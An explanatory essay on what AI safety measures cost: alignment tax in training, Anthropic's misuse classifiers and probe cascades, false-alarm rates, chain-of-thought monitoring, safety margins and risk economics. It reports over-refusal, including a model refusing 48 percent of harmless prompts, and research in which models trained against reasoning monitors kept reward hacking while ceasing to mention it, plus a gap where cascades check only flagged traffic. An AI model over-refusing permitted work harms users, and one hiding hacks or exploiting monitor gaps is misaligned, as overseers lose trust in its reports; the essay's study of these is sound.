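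The remainder still improves safety and, if the step is small enough, does not harm reasoning. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the average safety score rose from 44.03 to 92.80, while average capability fell only from 65.50 to 64.82. Models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters gained slightly in capability.

The abstract's claim of "effectively eliminating the safety tax" is too strong. The 7-billion model's score on one coding test fell from 39.76 to 33.73, a drop that isn't visible in the average. Its headline safety scores also come from a version that refused 48 percent of harmless but alarming-looking prompts, up from 5 percent before training; further training reduced this to 22 percent. And since the models practised mathematics and coding alongside safety, a fair comparison would be with a model that had the same practice but no safety training. A model that matches its old score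 could still be worse than it would have been with that practice alone.

Restoring a model's safety can take very little data. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, used 30 training prompts on VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model. At each step, they made 30 randomly altered copies of the model, moved its weights towards those of the copies that behaved best, and pulled the weights back towards their starting values. Unsafe output fell and the model largely kept its mathematical ability. But the same AI model judged the answers in training and in the final test, so some of the improvement may be specific to that judge.

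A lab can also train for safety during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to the pretraining data and reports a marginal effect on general capabilities. Outsiders mostly cannot use this method because they start with a model that has already been trained.

### When safety training makes a model more useful

Older evidence contradicts *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), which defines the safety tax as something that training "will inevitably" impose. Askell and colleagues gave models a prompt containing fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, then set them programming problems. The prompt made small models worse, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better with it.

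Bai and colleagues found the same pattern when they used RLHF to train models to be helpful and harmless. The paper calls the alignment tax on small models "severe". After RLHF, models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before on general language tests without worked examples, and equally well on tests with them. Similar training also improved the programming ability of models already specialised in code.

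Alignment training may make a model more useful to customers in ways that benchmarks don't measure. OpenAI's contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time, even though a comparison on benchmarks alone would have shown an alignment tax. A model without this training is hard to use because it continues the text of a question instead of answering it.

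That bonus probably comes mostly from learning to be helpful. Bai and colleagues found that a model trained to judge only helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and a model trained to judge only harmlessness did much worse than chance at judging helpfulness. Larger models were better at judging both. The results show that training as a whole can add at least as much capability as it removes, but they do not isolate how much the harmlessness training removes, which a lab needs to know when it considers adding more.

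### Why frontier costs remain uncertain

Most of these experiments use models far smaller than those the frontier labs sell. Bai and colleagues warned that extrapolating from small models could mislead, since their own results changed from a tax to a bonus as the models grew. Size alone evidently doesn't determine the tax, because InstructGPT's results changed in the other direction. Before OpenAI mixed in the original text, its models lost about 11 points on SQuADv2 at 1.3 billion parameters, 10 at 6 billion and 18 at 175 billion.

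The training method matters at least as much. An outsider typically adds a thousand or so safety examples to a finished model, whereas a lab can include safety data in every stage of training and spend months adjusting the mixture, which should make its tax smaller. But a lab guarding against novel attacks may train much harder for safety, and its model's most valuable capability may be working alone for hours, which a multiple-choice test would not measure. Sun and colleagues' largest experiment, on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, is closer to a lab's scale. The model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 86.63 to 85.29, while the share of its responses with sound safety reasoning rose from 38 to 73 percent.

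Comparing released models does little to isolate the effect of any one training choice, because the models differ in too many ways. Latif and colleagues found that the reasoning version of the open model OLMo 3 gave more unsafe answers than the ordinary version, but they could not attribute the gap to reasoning because the two versions also had different training data and objectives.

A lab could measure the alignment tax on its own model by training two copies from the same pretrained weights, replacing the safety examples in one with an equal amount of harmless material. It would repeat this at several strengths of safety training and publish the scores on difficult work, with refusals counted separately. OpenAI and Anthropic published simpler comparisons in 2022, but labs rarely do so for current models. A good copy without the safety training is expensive to train and dangerous if stolen.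 Safety is also so mixed into the rest of post-training that staff would have to argue about what to leave out. And a lab that published a large tax would be showing customers what they were missing. A lab that found no tax would have reason to advertise it, but it would still have to pay for the second copy to find out, so the lack of published results is only weak evidence of a large tax.

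## What safeguards cost once a model is in use

Some users find prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get a model to help with things its developers trained it to refuse, so labs run separate filters alongside the model. Unlike the capability lost in training, the cost of a filter recurs with every request.

### How a classifier screens requests and answers

The usual filter is a misuse classifier, a second, generally smaller model that scores text for danger. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the system Anthropic built for Claude. The team started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of subjects that are permitted (such as explaining school chemistry) or forbidden (such as purifying restricted chemicals). They used a language model to generate many invented requests and answers from these rules, then trained two classifiers on them. One checks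 the customer's request. The other checks Claude's answer as Claude writes it, re-estimating after each token (a word or part of a word) how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

Safety classifiers take compute to run, and lowering the threshold for blocking a request stops more legitimate requests along with the dangerous ones. Anthropic's classifiers cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one more request in every 260.

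People tried hardest to break an earlier prototype, which refused far more legitimate requests than the version with these modest drawbacks. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype, and in an estimated 3,000 hours or more, none found a method that got detailed answers to all ten test questions. The paper reports only automated tests of the later version.

### The cheaper successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the system's two classifiers with a single one that reads each answer together with the request. This used 50 percent more compute, but testers found serious weaknesses at roughly half the rate.

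They then cut the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to an expensive classifier. The cheap classifier cost about a third as much per exchange as the expensive one and passed on about 10 percent of traffic. It still accounted for 77 percent of the total cost because it ran on every exchange.

The team replaced the low-compute classifier with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already computes as it writes. In the paper's example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model. The probe passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second classifier, and whether that traffic is blocked depends on a weighted average of the two scores.

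| System | Compute for safeguards (first system = 100) | Real traffic refused (%) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073 | 0.019 |
| Single classifier for request and answer | 150 | 0.038 | 0.009 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.050 | 0.005 |

If the previous generation of classifiers added 23.7 percent to the cost of running a model, the final system adds about 0.8 percent. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a similar estimate of roughly 1 percent for Claude Opus 4 traffic. For a lab that spends $2 billion answering customers, the classifier bill would fall from $474 million to about $20 million.

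In the 2026 paper's own comparison, the new system refuses about a third less traffic than the previous generation, 0.05 percent compared with 0.073 percent. Anthropic also reports a larger drop of 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, but this compares figures from two different studies. The new system refuses slightly more than the cascade without a probe, but uses an eighth of the compute. Testers found only one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, which is too few to say precisely how much sturdier it is.

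### Why most blocked requests are innocent

Dangerous requests may be so rare that even a classifier with a low false-alarm rate blocks mostly innocent ones. Suppose that 1 request in 100,000 is an attempt to cause a catastrophe, and that a classifier wrongly blocks 1 in 1,000 innocent requests. Out of 100,000 requests, it will block about 100 innocent ones. Even if it also blocks the harmful one, about 99 percent of the requests it blocks will be innocent.

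In general, if b is the share of requests that are harmful, f the false-alarm rate and d the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, the number of innocent requests blocked for each harmful one is

f(1 − b) / (d·b).

In the example, about 50 innocent requests are flagged for each harmful one at a false-alarm rate of 0.05 percent, and about 380 at 0.38 percent. Raising the detection rate hardly helps, because it cannot exceed 100 percent.

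A single alarm is therefore weak evidence against a customer, and a lab that closed accounts after one alarm would mostly close the accounts of innocent customers. Waiting for several alarms helps less than one might expect, because a biologist who sets off the classifier once will probably set it off again with the next step of the same experiment.

A filter that blocks a hundred harmless requests for every harmful one may still be worth using. If each false alarm wastes $5 of someone's time, the hundred cost $500. Blocking the harmful request is worth that much if it lowers the probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe by more than one in 20 billion. If the harm were a $400 fraud instead, the false alarms would cost more than the fraud, even if the filter always prevented it. This is a reason to use strict classifiers only for the few subjects where the worst outcome is enormous, though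 even there a block achieves little if the person can get the same help from another model.

### Who gets blocked, and trusted access

Most people never ask a chatbot about pathogens, so a low rate of false alarms across all traffic can hide a high rate for the few who do. If 1 percent of requests concern sensitive biology, and all the false alarms fall on them, an overall rate of 0.05 percent means the classifier blocks 5 percent of legitimate biology requests. A researcher who sends 40 such requests a day would have two blocked. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, on its own, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Security researchers have a similar problem, because someone who wants to repair a software flaw and someone who wants to exploit it may both start by asking a model to find it.

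Labs can spare some of these people through trusted access, which gives vetted users a model or permissions that others don't get. Google did this with Gemini 4 Argon. At the start of October 2026, it limited the model to security experts and selected partners, according to גינזבורג (2026), in *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on trusted access and names a "Fairwind Program". Google Cloud also lists a separate model, "Gemini 4 Argon Cyber Permissive", whose name suggests that it refuses less security work.

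If vetting works, harmful requests are even rarer among approved users than among the public, so a strict filter would block more innocent requests for each harmful one, and the lab can reasonably loosen it for them. But the lab has to pay for the vetting, and a stolen account becomes more valuable to a criminal. Vetting also favours people backed by an institution. A professor can presumably prove what they do more easily than a student or a self-employed security researcher, who may still be blocked.

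### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Labs partly rely on reading a model's chain of thought to catch it misbehaving of its own accord. In almost every setting tested in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a monitor that read the chain of thought did substantially better than one that saw only the model's actions and answers. To be useful, the reasoning has to be clear enough for a person to follow and include everything needed to reach the answer. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) propose scoring models on both in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*.

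Keeping a model's reasoning readable can take more compute. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model at higher reasoning effort could perform about as well as a large model at lower effort, and it was easier to monitor. This is likely because a large model does more computation inside the network for each token, which a monitor that reads text cannot see.

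Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters solves a problem in 2,000 tokens, and one with 25 billion parameters needs 12,000. Compute per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the small model uses 50 percent more compute, but it writes six times as much reasoning for a monitor to check. OpenAI calls this extra compute a "monitorability tax". It also uses the term for a small loss of capability, because the lab could have used the extra compute to let the large model think longer and get slightly better answers.

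OpenAI trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences. It tested capability only on mathematics, science and coding, which were part of the models' training. The comparison also leaves out how long customers wait.

### Training against the written reasoning

An earlier OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, used "monitorability tax" for a different sacrifice. When a monitor catches a model planning to cheat in its chain of thought, the lab can penalise such plans during training. A little of this training made models more capable and better aligned, but too much led them to hide their intentions while they kept cheating. The paper concludes that labs may have to give up the benefit of training hard against the chain of thought to keep it informative.

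Google has since estimated the effect from an existing training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. They concern "reward hacks", ways to score well in training without doing the task as intended. During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

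If the number of hacks also rose by about 26 percent, there were about 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. The hacks visible in the reasoning fell from about 89 to about 80, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

In a comparable run without that pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is fairly good evidence that the pressure caused the model to stop mentioning it, though it comes from one small run that was not part of any production model. A lab that trained against the reasoning to save money would get a training signal almost for free, but it would risk the same result, which would make it much harder to tell whether the training had worked.

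### Why the costs fall, and why they rise

Much of the fall in classifier costs came from ordinary engineering. Updating the more expensive classifier and the software around it cut its compute by two-thirds, before any savings from the cascade. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the cascade to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images. The methods are public, so other labs can copy them. A classifier of a given size also makes up a smaller share of the total cost as the model it guards becomes more expensive to run.

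Some ways of reducing the compute or delay that safeguards add also weaken the protection. *Exstill* (2026) points out that the strong classifier in a cascade checks only what a classifier that uses less compute has flagged. OpenAI sometimes runs its slower safety checks separately from the answer to avoid keeping customers waiting, so some harmful text presumably reaches the customer before the check finishes.

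Safeguards become more expensive when people learn to get round them. Anthropic built the design that cost 50 percent more because its testers had found ways past the old one, and the next round of attacks may call for another expensive design. Labs also block more innocent requests as they guard against more kinds of harm. Ten classifiers for ten subjects, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.05 percent, could together block up to 0.5 percent of innocent requests, more than the first system blocked.

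AI agents are more expensive to monitor than chatbots, because they can act for hours on a single instruction and produce far more for a monitor to read. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI now looks for signs of misalignment in all the tool-using work its Astra model does for customers, at what it calls a significant compute cost. Better monitoring is more expensive still, since OpenAI found that monitors generally did better when they were larger and reasoned for longer. One way to limit the expense is to question a model about its reasoning only when something looks suspicious. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, such questions made misbehaviour easier to detect, and the models' reasoning about the questions helped much more than their answers did.

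## Safety margin: how far short of a danger threshold to stop

Filters and monitors cost money on every request, so a lab needs a rule for deciding which models require them. Frontier labs have often relied on a danger threshold, the capability level at which a model could cause severe harm without stronger safeguards. A lab can't tell exactly how far a model is from that threshold, so it has reason to act before the model gets there. The safety margin is the distance the lab deliberately leaves between the point where it acts and the threshold.

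Engineers express a margin as a factor of safety, which is the load that would break a structure divided by the largest load it should have to carry. A rope that snaps at 10 tonnes and never lifts more than 2 has a factor of 5. Engineers can choose that number sensibly because they can weigh the loads and pull sample ropes until they break.

A lab has much less information than an engineer does. The load corresponds to how much a model can help someone who intends harm, which grows as people learn to use the model. The strength corresponds to the safeguards, and the lab discovers their weak points mainly when someone gets past them. The failure point is the level of capability at which a real attack would succeed, and no lab can find it by experiment.

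### What the margin has to cover

If a lab believes that serious danger begins at capability T, it should act when its tests show T/k, where

k = e × u × g.

Here e allows for error in the tests, u for abilities that better prompting and tools will draw out later, and g for progress before the next test.

Safety margin calculations usually use the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. The human times are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in them as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

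Tests can also miss abilities that a model already has. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) recorded in its policy's update log that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the risk of a large underestimate to be low. But a model that succeeds 20 percent of the time will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 89 percent of the time, and someone who can recognise a good answer needs only one success. After release, users also keep finding better prompts and tools.

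Suppose that e and u are each 1.5 and g is 1.8. Then k is about 4, and a lab that thinks danger begins with 100-hour tasks should act when its tests show 25 hours.

### Progress between tests

Of the three, progress is the easiest to calculate. If the time horizon doubles every d months and t months pass between tests, then

g = 2^(t/d).

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time for task length at about 3.6 months. A lab that tests every three months therefore needs a safety margin of about a factor of 1.8. If its best model managed 27-hour tasks at one test, the lab should expect 48-hour tasks at the next.

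The estimate of d depends on the period and the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of about 196 days over the full record and 131 days since 2023. With the previous set of tasks, the estimate since 2023 was 165 days.

| Time between tests | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
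| 3 months | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

ErnestScribbler's corrections moved the doubling time by less than 10 percent, which would leave the three-month factor between 1.7 and 1.9. The larger problem is that capabilities jump from one model to the next. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) describes two models released two and a half months apart, with horizons of about 5 and 12 hours. The horizon grew by a factor of 2.4, when even a 3.6-month doubling time would predict 1.6. A lab that had left a margin of 1.8 for progress would have overshot.

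The margin also has to cover the time the lab spends testing and responding. METR's evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks. If testing takes two weeks and building the safeguards takes another four, the three-month factor rises from 1.8 to about 2.3. If the safeguards are ready in advance, it rises only to 1.9. Testing every new model before release shortens the gap for customers, but staff may already have been using the model.

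### Anthropic's buffer in effective compute

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set its margin in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic was to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. The tests were meant to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase below the threshold. This margin covered the fourfold gap between tests and left a factor of 1.5 for everything else.

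How long a sixfold buffer lasts depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, the buffer would last almost ten months. If progress were twice as fast, with effective compute growing 81-fold a year, the buffer would last less than five months.

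Anthropic could not reliably establish the sixfold compute buffer. In its October 2024 review, it admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to do so, and that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It had relied instead on observations and rough predictions, and thought the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. The difficulty was presumably that a lab can calculate a sixfold increase in compute much more easily than it can predict how much that increase would help someone planning a poisoning.

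In the same review, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because one round had finished three days late and it preferred good tests to rushed ones. More thorough testing reduces e, but a longer interval increases g. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the change raises g from 1.8 to 3.2, so the better tests would have to cut the other two allowances by almost half to make up for it.

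Later versions relied more on judgement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version in force in May 2025, let the company release a model under its existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, the February 2026 rewrite that also dropped the original pledge to pause, left even more to judgement. Anthropic wrote there that it could not specify in much detail which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold.

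### Claude Opus 4 and other precautionary ratings

The "sufficiently far" rule puts the burden of proof on the lab to show that a model is safely short of a danger threshold. Its hardest early test came in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

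Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called ASL-3. Anthropic had judged the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold, but saw some improvement on tests related to biological weapons. It decided then to prepare the ASL-3 safeguards for its next most advanced model, whether or not it could show they were necessary. Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the weapons tests, and some outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had examined. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, so it released the model with classifiers against biological weapons and tighter security for the weights. Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved less, did not approach the threshold.

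Anthropic took on the burden of safeguards against a danger it had not shown to exist. It expected the first version of the safeguards to have faults and wanted to find them before the safeguards became essential. It also kept the right to remove them if further tests showed that the model didn't need them. A reader of the critical post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* wondered how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. The safeguards are the same, but the decision to treat a model as if it had reached ASL-3 is provisional and so easier to reverse.

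Anthropic also reported that a model's status takes longer to determine as the model nears a threshold. A lab following this rule therefore has to pay to protect models that might be dangerous as well as those that are. If its tests get worse, it has to protect more models that don't need it, which gives it a financial reason to improve the tests. The expense also gives the lab a reason to be lenient about what counts as "sufficiently far" from the threshold.

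OpenAI has made similar choices under its own policy, the Preparedness Framework. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity, again without definitive evidence that the model could automate attacks from start to finish. The cybersecurity precaution probably affects more legitimate customers, because GPT-5.3-Codex is a programming model and programmers run into security questions far more often than most people ask about pathogens.

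Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has been harder to apply. In February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said ruling this out was becoming more difficult and more subjective than it would like. Under the current policy, a model can meet the threshold if AI progress runs at twice its earlier rate and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. METR then investigated the pace of progress inside the company and estimated that it had roughly doubled, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

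Anthropic said in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, thinks in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already has. The central estimate is about 2 and the range extends well above that, so a lab keeping any safety margin would treat the threshold as crossed. One consequence would be an outside review of any risk report that Anthropic redacted heavily, which seems a small burden. Outsiders can't check the estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

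### What the EU code requires

The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explicitly makes a safety margin part of accepting risk. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its provisions for the most advanced models are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Companies that sign must define measurable risk tiers in terms of what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. (They may use other criteria for some less central risks.) When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin has to take account of three kinds of uncertainty:

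- changes in the source of the risk, such as capabilities that improve after the assessment
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, or a poor record of accuracy in similar assessments
- safeguards that people might circumvent, disable or subvert.

The first two match the parts of k. The third corresponds to the engineer's worry about the strength of the rope. A lab that calculates its margin from capability alone will miss it. A filter that attackers can defeat in a day gives a model little protection.

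The code doesn't specify the size of the margin or how to calculate it, but its mention of past accuracy suggests a method. A lab could predict each model's results before testing it, record the prediction errors, and choose a margin that would have covered nearly all of them.

The reporting rules may matter more than the definition. Before selling a model in the EU, a company must give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for accepting the risk, including its safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also estimate when its models will pass the next tier. If the risk will foreseeably become unacceptable soon, the company must act before proceeding. A regulator could use these reports to ask why a company chose a factor of 2 instead of 4, though the answer might not become public.

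### False alarms and missed dangers

A wider margin produces more false alarms, in which a lab applies safeguards to a harmless model, but fewer missed dangers. Labs can balance the two with the cost-loss rule. If a safeguard costs C and would prevent an expected loss of D in a model that is past the threshold, it is worth using when the probability that the model is past it exceeds C/D.

If D is $10 billion, a filter that costs $50 million is worth adding at a probability of 0.5 percent, whereas a delay that costs $2 billion and prevents the same loss is worth it only at 20 percent. The lab should therefore use a wider margin for the filter. If errors in testing and elicitation follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of 1.5, the lab should allow for a factor of 2.8 for the filter and 1.4 for the delay. Multiplying each by 1.8 for three months of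 progress gives 5.1 and 2.5. If danger begins with 100-hour tasks, the lab should add the filter when its tests show that the model can do tasks of about 20 hours, and delay at about 40 hours.

When a lab can't rule out that a model has crossed a danger threshold, it has good reason to add a safeguard with few drawbacks, but much less reason to accept a delay with serious ones. The margin should be especially wide for security against theft, because a lab can relax security later but can't retrieve stolen weights.

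Besides blocking legitimate work, false alarms may lead staff to take a threshold less seriously, after several models pass it and nothing happens.

### When the measure is wrong

A precise margin can give false comfort if the lab measures the wrong thing. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which equal steps mean equal changes. A small rise in a benchmark score might accompany a huge gain in real ability, or hardly any. If Lewis is right, a lab can't know how much protection a factor of 1.8 provides.

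Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks time horizons make models look too capable. At an 80 percent success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's measure are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A lab that relied on the extrapolations might act far too early. But performance on ordinary research is also a poor guide to danger, because an attacker can often try again after a failure and needs to succeed only once.

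The time horizon has a demonstrable flaw as a measure. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned in April that METR's chart might soon be obsolete, and METR itself called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was then using. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. A model could therefore cross that whole range after a slight improvement, and a margin of 1.8 would have given almost no protection there. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises more steadily with the logarithm of human time, which makes the measure more suitable for current models.

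Even a perfect measure of a model's software ability would not measure danger in biology. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work, a difference that would far exceed any of the factors calculated here. A lab worried about pathogens has to test what a novice can do with the model's help. The 3.6-month doubling time is more useful for deciding how often to run that test than for judging how far away the danger is.

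A lab can avoid part of the problem by comparing models with each other instead of measuring how far each is from the threshold. Lewis accepts that benchmarks can roughly rank models, even if they can't show how much better one is than another. If a new model does no better than an older one on any relevant test, the lab can reasonably keep the older model's safeguards, provided they have held up in use. Opus 4 clearly beat Sonnet 3.7 on the weapons tests, so Anthropic could tell that its earlier finding no longer applied without knowing the distance to the threshold.

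## How much it is worth paying to reduce catastrophic risk

To choose a safeguard, a lab needs to know roughly how large a loss it would prevent. It could roughly estimate the cost of repairing the damage from a botnet, but if the loss is the death of everyone alive, it has to put a price on human life. Governments already do this for much smaller dangers, and a few economists have extended the method to AI.

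### A price for small risks of death

The "value of a statistical life" comes from what people will give up for slightly better odds. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. US agencies use values of about $10 million or more, according to the economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*

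If preventing a death is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP. He doesn't claim that this was the right amount. A 1 percent risk is a fairly cautious starting point for AI, because the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

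### Jones's model

In the model, a typical person has income y, spends x on reducing the risk of extinction, and consumes the rest, c = y − x. After a period of some years, extinction happens with probability δ(x). If it doesn't, the person enjoys a remaining life worth V. The person chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))βV,

where u is the satisfaction from consumption and β discounts the future. At the best choice,

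u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV.

The left side is the satisfaction lost by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the value of the extra safety that the dollar buys. This is the cost-loss rule again, except that a dollar matters more to someone who has already given up a lot. If s is the share of income spent on safety, the condition becomes

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × βV/(u′(c)c).

The first factor, η, is the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The second is the size of the risk. The third is the value of remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Americans consumed about $56,000 each in 2023, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption.

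For a rough lower bound, Jones assumes an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

That is about $520 billion a year for the United States. Jones called spending at least this much "likely optimal" in the January 2025 draft, but had changed this to "could be optimal" by March. The softer wording seems right, because the 0.01 is a guess.

In the full model, the effectiveness of spending depends on how much is spent. The baseline risk is 1 percent over ten years, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. The best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

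This is almost nine times the lower bound, and the whole difference comes from effectiveness. At the baseline optimum η is 0.275, not 0.01, while the other two factors are smaller than in the rough calculation. Jones also changed one assumption at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
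| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2 |
| Danger comes after 5 years | 16.9 |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 |

The best amount to spend on safety falls if the spending becomes either more or less effective. Ineffective spending reduces risk too little to justify much of it, and if spending works very well, a smaller sum achieves most of the reduction.

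### When the best amount is nothing

The model recommends no spending when even the first dollar buys too little safety. This happens, approximately, when

ξ × T × W < 1.

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years of spending, and W is what people would pay to escape the removable risk, in years of GDP. The baseline product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and it would be best to spend nothing.

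In the exact solution to the baseline case, paying to reduce the risk is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 0.24 percent. Someone who believes the risk is 0.1 percent should pay nothing, while someone who believes it is 1 percent should pay 15.8 percent of GDP. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, including risks from 0 to 2 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1 percent of the runs. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of the runs, and Jones's published chapter bases its main claim on this more modest figure.

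Results in which optimal spending is zero are a poor argument against cheap safeguards. In the baseline, spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years removes only about 7 percent of the removable risk, and the first billion dollars reduce risk barely more than the last. In practice, some early measures, such as Anthropic's latest classifiers, are probably well worth their cost.

### Paying for certainty

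Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, arrive at much larger sums, partly because they ask a different question. They suppose that AI has taken over the main decisions in the economy, and ask what share of consumption people would give up every year, forever, to eliminate the risk of extinction. With a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and a further 1 percent chance 50 years later, the share is at least 10 percent. With a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, annual growth of 30 percent and a discount rate of 3 percent, it is 87.5 percent.

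Fast growth makes these sacrifices smaller than they sound. When consumption grows by 30 percent a year, giving up 87.5 percent of it delays each standard of living by about seven years, and giving up 10 percent delays it by about four months.

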